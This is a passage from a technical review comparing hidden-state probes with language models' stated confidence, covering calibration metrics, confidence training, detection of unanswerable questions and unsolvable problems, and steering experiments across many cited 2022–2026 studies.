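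Recalibrating a model's stated confidence can eliminate a probe's advantage in expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence for 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and 60 percent for another 100, of which 30 are right. Its ECE is 0.30. A probe that assigns 0.6 to the first group and 0.3 to the second has an ECE of 0, but it ranks the answers exactly as the model did. The labels used to train the probe could also have been used to adjust the model's stated confidence to the same values.

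*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of confidence measures on the same items, using eight open-weight models with 7 to 46.7 billion parameters. The first task was to judge whether each of 13,600 statements was true. Half were false because the researchers had swapped in a wrong detail, such as a birthplace. The second task was to predict whether the model would answer a short factual question correctly. Trained probes gave the most reliable scores. In models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers were reasonable alternatives.

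Their measure depended only on how the scores ranked the items, so it did not measure calibration. The test was also easy for the probes, because their 54,000 training statements were produced by the same procedure as the test statements. Mahaut and colleagues found that a model's confidence often changed when they paraphrased or translated a statement, which is a problem for any method tested on a single wording.

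### A forecaster that overstates its chances

Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that reinforcement learning had made better at predicting events from news summaries. In one example, the model had to predict which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. The model reasons, answers and states a probability. The prompt already encourages accurate probabilities by explaining that a scoring rule will penalize misplaced confidence.

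Sarfati and colleagues' probe combined hidden states from across the prompt and the reasoning. On 3,020 answers to 302 questions, it ranked answers no better than the stated confidence did, but it was much better calibrated. Answers with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70 percent of the time, and those with 0.75 were right 44 percent. The researchers then repeated the experiment with two general-purpose models without special training in forecasting.

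| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Recalibration can fix the forecaster's kind of error, because turning 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44 takes only labels, which were already used to train the probe. Sarfati and colleagues did not compare the probe with a corrected version of the forecaster's stated confidence, so the first row shows that the model's stated confidence is too high but not that its hidden states contain a better estimate. The probe's calibration also depended on its design, since another type of probe ranked answers well but was persistently overconfident. Sarfati and colleagues seem to have picked the best of 756 combinations of probe type, layer and position using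 the same test questions, which may slightly overstate the probe's performance.

On questions from two other news sources, the probe was still better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 on sports questions and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera questions. The AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587 on the Al Jazeera questions, and recalibration can't fix such poor ranking.

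The probes read the two GLM models' reasoning up to the final answer, but that reasoning often contained a draft of the answer or a probability, so a probe could have used a conclusion the model had already written down. Removing drafted answers left only 423 of 2,960 responses from GLM-4.7-Flash usable. On these, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055, with a confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so there may be no real lead. Removing early probabilities left 1,747 responses from GLM-4.5-Air and a lead of 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149. Sarfati and colleagues therefore claim only better calibration for GLM-4.7-Flash, but both better calibration and better ranking for GLM-4.5-Air. These comparisons again used uncorrected stated confidence.

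Their mathematics experiment is fairer because it includes token probability and recalibrates the rival signals. They trained Qwen3-8B with a method that separately rewards correct answers and well-calibrated stated confidence. They then trained probes on ordinary mathematics problems and tested the probes on 145 harder competition problems, each attempted four times.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best rival | ECE, probe | ECE, best rival |
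|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.894 | 0.752 (token probability) | 0.083 | 0.270 (recalibrated token probability) |
| After calibration training | 0.929 | 0.865 (token probability) | 0.143 | 0.125 (recalibrated stated confidence) |

After the training, the probe still ranked answers best, but it lost its advantage in calibration once stated confidence was also recalibrated with labels. Recalibrated stated confidence had the lower calibration error, and it could also be better calibrated than the probe on problems like those in the probe's training set. P(True) is the only baseline missing from this test.

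The researchers work at Goodfire, which develops tools for reading model internals, and Eternis, which built the forecaster. Both companies have an interest in showing that probes are useful. Goodfire's research software ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the results. They did report the calibration result that was unfavorable to the probe, and their probes trained on random labels performed at chance, as they should. Independent replication is still stronger evidence than either of these.

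### Reasoning models and unfamiliar questions

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a near-replication on two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer, using only TriviaQA, then tested it on TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions. The probe beat the stated confidence in all 24 comparisons of AUROC, ECE and Brier score. The table gives the calibration results for Qwen3-14B.

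| Test | Answers that were right | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

These figures also use uncorrected stated confidence, but a correction would help less here. If the model states 90 percent confidence on almost every question, a correction fitted on TriviaQA would lower that to about 73 percent, which is still far too high for SimpleQA, where only 6.6 percent of answers are right. Xi and colleagues report that recalibrating stated confidence rarely transfers from one set of questions to another. The probe's scores, however, fell along with the model's accuracy, even though the probe was trained on the easier questions.

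The probe's AUROC was also higher, at 0.913 against 0.812 on EntityQuestions and 0.826 against 0.705 on NQ-open. But all four tests consist of short factual questions. When Xi and colleagues tried the probe on mathematics problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched the share of answers that were correct.

Most of the probe's ability to rank answers came from recognizing which questions the model could answer. When Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, the AUROC fell to 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer. *Inside-Out* reported better results for probes on this kind of comparison, but its probe was trained on pairs of answers to the same question.

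*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern for models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still separate two answers to the same question. A probe's contribution therefore depends on the model and on what the baseline already contains.

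*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes have a similar advantage over stated confidence in open-source models. On factual recall and logical reasoning, probes nearly halved the calibration error and raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15, but the gains on mathematics were modest. Probes were usually better calibrated when they read hidden states from after the solution rather than before it.

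### One model, three confidence ratings

Comparing internal signals with a model's stated confidence assumes that the model has a single stated confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0.

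If the three formats measured the same thing, a model should rate the same answers highly in all three. Before collecting the data, the researchers set 0.60 as the minimum rank correlation for treating the formats as one signal. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and phrases, 0.25 between phrases and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

The models' decisions to pass were inconsistent with their stated confidence. Under the scoring rule, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − 2(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive whenever p is above two-thirds. In the numerical format, the models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. They should have answered nearly all of those questions, but they passed on 26.8 percent of them.

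Part of the problem is that stated confidence barely varies. It is almost always above 90, so it can't correlate strongly with errors. Larger models may use the scale better. But the result means that a probe that beats stated confidence may only be beating one badly chosen prompt. A stricter test would compare the probe with the prompt format that works best for each model, chosen on separate questions.

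*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on hidden states with confidence that the model stated either before or after answering. On TriviaQA, which method predicted errors better depended on when the model stated its confidence, and the better timing differed between models. Llama 3 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.783 after answering and 0.591 before, compared with 0.647 for the best classifier on plain hidden states. Gemma 2 9B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.592 after answering and 0.742 before, compared with 0.616 for the hidden-state classifier.

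The classifier may partly explain why the internal signals did worse in those two cases. Liu, Jain and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees, instead of linear probes. Features computed from each layer with the logit lens did slightly better than the best stated confidence, scoring 0.790 for Llama and 0.747 for Gemma. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, plain hidden states did better than both kinds of stated confidence in all six models.

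### Training a model to state a better number

If a probe can find a better estimate in the hidden states, it may be possible to train the model to state that estimate. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried something similar with Gemma 3 4B, after preregistering the plan and success criteria. The original model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7 percent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.554. To set training targets, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and counted how many were right. The target confidence was 5 percent if none were right and 95 percent if all ten were.

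The plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that it would not learn wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets, which left almost only high targets in the training data. The model's AUROC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent, so the registered experiment failed.

Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain did not come only from learning a new format. But almost all of the model's stated confidences were now either 5 or 95 percent. Answers with 95 percent confidence were right 77.1 percent of the time, and those with 5 percent confidence were right 22.3 percent of the time, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy again fell by more than 7 points.

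On the original model's answers, first-token uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.701, and the six probes ranged from 0.619 to 0.837. The model's stated confidence after training therefore did better than first-token uncertainty but worse than the best probe. Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves, but counting the right answers requires an answer key, which a user wouldn't have. The successful version was not the registered one, and the result comes from one training run on one small model.

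Xi and colleagues used the probe to set the confidence targets for training. They sampled 20 reasoned answers per question and replaced the confidence stated in each with the probe's score. In one example, Qwen3-14B names York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with 85 percent confidence. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe gives York 66 percent, so the training text still answers York but states 66 percent confidence. After another model checked that the wording suited the new number, Xi and colleagues trained the base version of the model on the edited texts.

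The trained model's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on the other factual tests. Using the average probe score for a question as the target for all its answers lowered the ECE on the other tests further, to 0.099. This fits the finding that the probe's scores depend mostly on the question, not the individual answer. Training on the same kind of text without changing the confidence numbers barely improved calibration.

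Xi and colleagues also tried training targets based on the share of samples that were right. That share estimates accuracy better than the probe does, but training on it produced a less well-calibrated model. They suggest that the model can learn to state what its hidden states already represent, but can only memorize the rest. Users of the model trained on the probe's estimates get most of the probe's advantage in calibration without access to the model's internals.

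Reinforcement learning can also reward good confidence directly. One such method, RLCR, gives the reward

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.1. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c equals p. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right.

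Several studies have reported that confidence trained in this way beats a separately trained classifier. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, argue that those classifiers were trained for too long. In their experiments, extra training kept improving a classifier's fit to its training data but worsened its Brier score on unfamiliar tests from 0.184 to 0.258. They then stopped the classifier's training earlier and compared the two approaches again. The table gives the results for a Qwen3 8B model trained with RLCR, with both signals scoring the same answers.

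| Training data | Test data | AUROC, stated | AUROC, classifier | ECE, stated | ECE, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Similar questions | 0.596 | 0.753 | 0.100 | 0.081 |
| Factual questions | Other tests | 0.646 | 0.719 | 0.171 | 0.224 |
| Mathematics | Similar problems | 0.625 | 0.828 | 0.115 | 0.068 |
| Mathematics | Other tests | 0.600 | 0.662 | 0.272 | 0.249 |

The classifier ranked answers better in every row. It was also better calibrated on familiar data, but on other tests, whether it was better calibrated depended on its training data. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of the model for correctness alone. On that version, their classifier had a higher AUROC than token probability and P(True) in all four settings.

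This comparison meets most of the conditions for fairness, because the model was also trained with labels to state its confidence. But the classifier is a full copy of a language model with all its weights retrained to score answers, so it may have learned to assess answers in ways the original model never did. The result is good evidence that a separate classifier can predict errors better than a model's trained self-report, but weaker evidence that the model's hidden states already contained the better estimate.

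### Changes that the written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning is another kind of self-report, and a reader might judge a forecast by it instead of by the stated probability. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether this reasoning reflects the evidence by removing one news article at a time from the 8-billion-parameter forecaster's prompts. This moved the stated probability by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of them, or 23 percent, the written reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt.

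The probe's score followed these shifts more closely than the reasoning did. Across 1,792 cases, including some where the researchers had added a false article, changes in the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecast. Changes in the reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.22 with changes in the forecast, measured only on the cases where the researchers had removed an article. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5 percent of the time.

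Sarfati and colleagues go too far in calling the probe a "lie detector". They measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and strings of characters, so a different argument in similar words could have counted as no change. Each forecast was an average of three runs, so some shifts of just over 0.05 may have been due to chance. The forecaster also usually disclosed the influence of misleading evidence. When given a false article, it adopted the claim and cited it in 81.2 percent of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5 percent.

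The stated probability itself shifted in these experiments, so a user who ran both prompts could have seen the change without a probe. The result therefore suggests that hidden states are a better guide than written reasoning to what influenced a forecast, but it does not show that they are better than stated confidence. In the 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster, stated confidence was nearly the same whether or not the model reasoned first (rank correlation 0.90).

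Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large or the result of adding instead of multiplying. A linear probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997, while the best signal from token probabilities reached 0.57 to 0.69. The probe also detected kinds of error that weren't in its training data, with an AUROC above 0.91 for each.

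Yet the same probe could not predict which planted errors would make the final answer wrong, with an AUROC close to chance (0.47 to 0.53). Stated confidence did not predict this either, because the models gave almost only very high or very low values and were wrong about equally often with both. Replacing the corrupted step with a newly generated one made the probe flag far fewer problems, but the final answers did not improve correspondingly.

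Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect corruption, not to predict wrong answers, so another probe on the same hidden states might have predicted them better. The models also solved only 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems in the standard setting, so there were few correct answers for an error to change. In a mode that reasons at length, one model's accuracy on corrupted problems fell to 1.2 percent, but it wrote only about 90 tokens on average and may not have had room to finish. The experiment still shows that detecting an error in the context and predicting a wrong answer are different tasks, and that near-perfect performance on one is little evidence of good performance on the other.

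### Ranking and calibration

Ghosh and colleagues provide the most direct way to compare the two, because they scored the same 842 answers with three signals and used labels to calibrate all of them. Alongside stated confidence (as one of the five phrases) and a probe, they measured how often ten sampled answers agreed. They split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

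Reliability is a squared form of calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level is from overall accuracy, so a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones scores high. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right. Here that share is 28 percent, so uncertainty is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20, for every signal.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
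|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement of ten answers | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The model's stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but the worst Brier score. It was well calibrated mainly because it stayed close to the average accuracy. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, even though Ghosh and colleagues had trained it to predict whether the model's answers would vary, not whether they were right. Agreement among the model's answers did best, but measuring it requires generating ten answers.

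So internal signals are usually better than stated confidence at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On Cacioli's original model, the best probe led by 0.28 in AUROC. In Xu and colleagues' mathematics test, the classifier led by 0.20 even after training had improved the stated confidence. But the probe had no lead on the forecaster's answers, and on TriviaQA Llama 3 8B's stated confidence beat the classifier on plain hidden states. Stated confidence is also a weak baseline. In the competition mathematics test, the probe led token probability by only 0.064 after calibration training. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), probes on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached an AUROC of about 0.81, just 0.035 above a classifier that used only text features. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that, when choosing between answers, whether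 hidden states appeared to win depended on the output baseline.

Uncorrected stated confidence is nearly always worse calibrated than a probe, often by a large margin, mostly because the probe has been fitted to labelled examples and the stated confidence hasn't. When researchers also used labels to improve stated confidence, its calibration error was similar to the probe's or lower, as in Ghosh and colleagues' matched answers and the mathematics test after calibration training. The probe's advantage in calibration appears when the questions change, as in Xi and colleagues' factual tests, where a fixed correction to stated confidence would fail. However, the same probe's probabilities did not stay calibrated on mathematics. Someone who has labelled examples close to the questions that matter can correct a model's stated confidence without access to its internals, but without such examples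 they can't assume that a probe's probabilities are right either.

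## Can the limits of a model's knowledge be read before it answers?

Many of the probes compared so far read hidden states after the model had reasoned or answered, when any error had already happened. A signal at the end of the question would be more useful, because software could use it to have the model look something up or say "I don't know" before it writes anything false. But a model can lack a good answer for different reasons.

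| Limit | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not learned the fact | "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" (there is no such player) | The model's training |
| The text supplied does not contain the answer | "When did the NBA add the three point line?", asked about a passage on a soccer league | The passage and the question |
| The problem has no solution | "How many license plates have two different letters, if the two letters must be the same?" | The problem alone |

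Suppose a model must answer from a passage that doesn't give the year the NBA added the three-point line. The model should reply that the passage doesn't give the year, even if it remembers that it was 1979. Whether a passage contains an answer or a problem has a solution is the same for every model, so a probe could predict either from properties of the text alone.

### Facts the model has not learned

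In an early attempt in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they knew the answer. Unlike P(True), this estimate, called P(IK) for "I know", doesn't require a proposed answer. The estimates were good on questions like those in training and partly carried over to other tasks, where they were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint toward solving a mathematics problem, so it reflected what the model could answer with the help available, not only what it had memorized.

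In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) used a linear probe at the last token of the question to predict whether a model knew the answer. They tested five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on questions that GPT-3.5 had written from Wikipedia passages. Each model answered every question five times. A question counted as known if all five answers were right and unknown if all five were wrong. The best probes were more than 85 percent accurate in most settings, and accuracy rose quickly through the early and middle layers.

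These labels make the task easier than it is in practice, because they leave out every question that a model sometimes gets right. They are also relative, because Liang and colleagues scored answers by consistency and counted those above the 65th percentile as right and those below the 35th as wrong. A model that knew almost everything would therefore have had the same share of "wrong" answers as one that knew very little.

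### Recognizing a name

A model's decision to answer seems to depend partly on whether it recognizes the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

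They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the hidden state at the last token of each name into features, and scored each feature:

score = (share of known names where it is active) − (share of unknown names where it is active)

A feature that is active on 80 percent of known names and 5 percent of unknown ones would score 0.75. Some features might be active only on basketball players, so the researchers compared each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of name and chose the feature with the highest. They did the same in reverse for unknown names. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

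These features came from the base model, but they also affected the version trained to chat. Adding the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. The model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown without steering, but invented an answer when the known-name feature was added. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the experiment is better evidence that these features can affect whether the model answers than of how much they normally do. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

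Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. In later layers, some attention components copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These components pay less attention to unknown names, and adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to known names too.

In 2025, Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to ht0324's review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model has a "default refusal" circuit that treats a name as unfamiliar. Features for known names, such as Michael Jordan's, inhibit this circuit so that the model can answer.

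This arrangement could explain some of the answers that models confidently make up. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model can't recall the fact it was asked for, so the model writes something plausible. A probe that detects familiarity would miss this error, because a model can recognize a name without knowing a given fact about the person. In the hidden states, the error can look like successful recall.

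Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for a signal that the model was about to answer wrongly. They took questions that a chat version of Gemma 2B had answered instead of refusing, and compared features at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. That is modest, but a probe on the whole hidden state might do better than a single feature. The feature was also active on news text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation, so it may represent missing information in general. Asking the model directly was a poor substitute, because Gemma 2 2B leaned toward "Yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew a name, even for unknown names.

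### Questions the passage can't answer

In a reading test, a model should reply "unanswerable" when the passage doesn't contain the answer. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters, using a plain prompt and one that mentioned that the question might be unanswerable. The researchers also used 800 labelled examples to train a linear probe on the final layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply.

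They measured success at detecting unanswerable questions with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged. The table shows F1 as a percentage on two of the tests. SQuAD 2.0 uses one passage per question, while MuSiQue requires the model to combine several.

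| Test and model | Answers, plain prompt | Answers, prompt with hint | Probe, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Flan-T5 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| SQuAD, Flan-UL2 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| SQuAD, OPT-IML | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| MuSiQue, Flan-T5 | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| MuSiQue, Flan-UL2 | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 |
| MuSiQue, OPT-IML | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 |

With the plain prompt, the probe seemed to reveal far more knowledge than the models' answers expressed. When the hint offered abstention as an option, the answers beat the probe on SQuAD, so most of that gap existed because the plain prompt had not offered it. On MuSiQue, the probe still led by 3 to 21 points. The hint also lowered the models' F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3 percent.

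The third test, based on Google searches, is less informative. The probes scored between 85 and 88, but 69 percent of the test's questions were unanswerable, so replying "unanswerable" every time would have scored 82. The same strategy would have scored 67 on SQuAD and 57 on MuSiQue.

Slobodkin and colleagues also found signs of information about answerability in the outputs. When they had a model keep several candidate replies instead of one, the candidates often included an acknowledgement that the question was unanswerable, even though the top reply was made up. To test whether Flan-UL2 uses this information, they removed everything from its hidden states that a linear probe could use to predict answerability. The F1 of its answers on SQuAD fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The removal also did some wider damage, but this was much smaller. The share of answerable questions the model got exactly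 right fell from 87.1 to 82.0 percent.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, chose a direction by its effect on the model instead of by how well it sorted examples. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, with a prompt that allowed the model to abstain. At every layer, and at each token between the end of the question and the start of the reply, they computed the mean difference between unanswerable and answerable examples. They then added each of these candidate directions to the hidden states on held-out questions and measured the probability p that the reply would begin with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". A candidate's score was the average of

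log(p / (1 − p))

which is −2.2 when p is 0.1 and 2.2 when p is 0.9. They kept the candidate with the highest score.

The chosen direction detected unanswerable questions slightly less well than logistic regression on familiar data, but its recall fell less on new datasets, by 7.4 percent on average compared with 30.2 percent for logistic regression. Logistic regression transferred better to MuSiQue on overall F1, though. Resetting the direction's cut-off for each dataset closed most of the remaining gap, but this requires labelled examples from that dataset, and logistic regression did not get the same correction.

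When Lavi and colleagues steered the models strongly along the direction, the models abstained on 96.8 percent of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2 percent of answerable ones. Steering the opposite way reduced these figures to 19.4 and 2.0 percent. The direction clearly influences whether a model abstains, but strengthening it doesn't help the model judge when it should. This isn't surprising, because the researchers selected the direction for making the word "unanswerable" more likely. It may represent the reply the model is about to give more than whether the passage answers the question.

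The direction detected more unanswerable questions than the models' replies did. Some of that advantage could come from fitting the direction's cut-off on labelled examples, as in the logic problems where Qwen3-0.6B always wrote YES. Lavi and colleagues also reviewed 100 of the direction's errors and judged that the label was wrong in 26 of them.

Their directions also worked to some extent on questions without a passage. With a new cut-off, F1 was 71 to 79 on a test that includes subjective and philosophical questions, and 59 to 62 on questions with false premises.

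### Problems with no solution

The ReliableMath benchmark has 313 solvable math problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, made by removing a necessary number or introducing a contradiction. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) gave these problems to seven models with 4 to 31 billion parameters and trained two linear probes on each model. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is solvable. The verbalization probe predicts whether the model's written solution treats the problem as solvable, as labeled by a larger model.

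On a longer version of the license plate problem, Llama 3.1 8B multiplied the choices and answered 1,170. The knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable, but the verbalization probe indicated that the model was treating it as solvable.

Xiros and colleagues then added a hint that the problem was very likely unsolvable and counted how often each probe's verdict changed on unsolvable problems. The table gives both probes' AUROC across all prompts, followed by the percentage of cases where one or both verdicts changed. An asterisk marks models that reason before responding, and their figures cover only the final response.

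| Model | AUROC, knowledge | AUROC, verbalization | Only verbalization changed | Only knowledge changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.84 | 35.8 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B* | 0.73 | 0.90 | 36.6 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 29.5 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking* | 0.87 | 0.94 | 44.1 | 8.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.85 | 27.1 | 9.6 | 12.2 |
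| Qwen3 30B Thinking* | 0.85 | 0.93 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 55.2 | 8.4 | 6.7 |

The hint made the models abstain on more of the unsolvable problems, but they still rarely gave up on solvable ones. Xiros and colleagues conclude that hints mainly change what a model says about solvability, not what it knows.

Part of this pattern follows from the fact that the probes were trained on hidden states pooled from all the prompts. Because a problem's solvability doesn't depend on the prompt but what the model says does, training pushes the knowledge probe to ignore the prompt and the verbalization probe to respond to it. The verbalization probe would therefore tend to change more often even if the model had no belief about solvability. The knowledge probe wasn't very stable either. Its prediction changed on 15 to 30 percent of the problems, including those where both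 probes changed.

Another limitation is that the "knowledge" label describes the problem's true status, not the model. A probe could predict this label by detecting that the model recognizes a contradiction, or by detecting traces of the editing, such as an extra condition or an oddly incomplete sentence. Xiros and colleagues did not train a classifier on the text alone, which would have shown how much of the result these traces could explain.

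*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of how language models represent geometric drawings, does include a comparison of this kind. It also tests probes with shuffled labels and probes on a model with random weights. If a probe works on the random-weight model, the information was already easy to read from the input, and the model didn't have to learn it.

The prompts may have given the knowledge probe another clue. One prompt listed possible reasons a problem was unsolvable, and the researchers used it only with unsolvable problems. The training data seem to include these examples, since 81 percent of the data came from unsolvable problems, compared with 78 percent of the benchmark. If so, a probe could gain some accuracy just by recognizing that prompt.

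The probes don't detect the limits of a model's knowledge before it answers, because they use hidden states from 20 tokens spread across its written solution. The best evidence for an early signal comes from the DeepSeek model. Its knowledge probe did better than chance from the first part of the reasoning and stayed roughly level, while its verbalization probe started lower and improved until the final answer.

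### Does the model use what the probe reads?

If the knowledge probe detects a belief, changing that belief should affect whether the model abstains. Steering along the probe's direction changed how often two Qwen3 models abstained. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, it changed the probes' readings but not how often the models abstained.

Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, report another case where steering had no effect. They probed three models with 4 to 24 billion parameters at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any solution. They labeled each problem by whether the model itself solved it, not by whether a solution exists. A linear probe was right about 74 percent of the time on 423 solved and 423 unsolved mathematics problems, matched for topic and length.

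Sanyal and colleagues then added the probe's weights to the hidden state. On hard mathematics problems, the average probability the probe gave to success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but accuracy stayed at 8.4 percent. Subtracting the weights on problems the models usually solved also left accuracy unchanged. They interpret this "solvability belief" as tracking whether a model will succeed without affecting the outcome.

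The change in the probe's reading shows little about the model, because it follows from arithmetic. If w is the probe's weights, h the hidden state and α the steering strength, then

w·(h + αw) = w·h + α|w|²

so any positive α raises the score, whatever the later layers do with the result. It is also unclear why accuracy should have changed. Confidence doesn't supply a method that the model lacks, just as a student who feels sure of passing still can't solve an unfamiliar equation. A belief about success should affect whether the model attempts the problem and how sure it claims to be, but the experiment measured only accuracy. The result is therefore compatible with the experiments where steering changed abstention.

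Sanyal and colleagues' explanation, that assessment and execution are separate systems, has a similar weakness. They base it on the finding that hidden states vary along more dimensions at the end of the prompt (roughly 34 to 44) than during reasoning (roughly 16 to 18), but one system could still influence the other despite this difference.

A steering experiment that finds no effect also needs a check that the method could have produced one. That check failed in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), where steering toward a different answer changed none of 400 answers. The paper therefore draws no causal conclusion from its steering experiment. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along a direction for the audience's expertise also had no effect, although a probe could read that expertise almost perfectly from the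 hidden states.

### From a signal to an abstention

A signal that changes how often a model abstains is useful only if it does so on the right questions. *Nudgeability* (2026) measures the size of the change and its targeting separately, in reasoning models that could either answer directly or delegate to a tool. Inserting one sentence of confidence or doubt into the reasoning shifted the rate of direct answers by a median of 20.6 percentage points in open-weight models, and by 53 to 70 points in larger ones. But a median of only 42 percent of the changed decisions were well targeted, about 2 points better than changing the same number at random.

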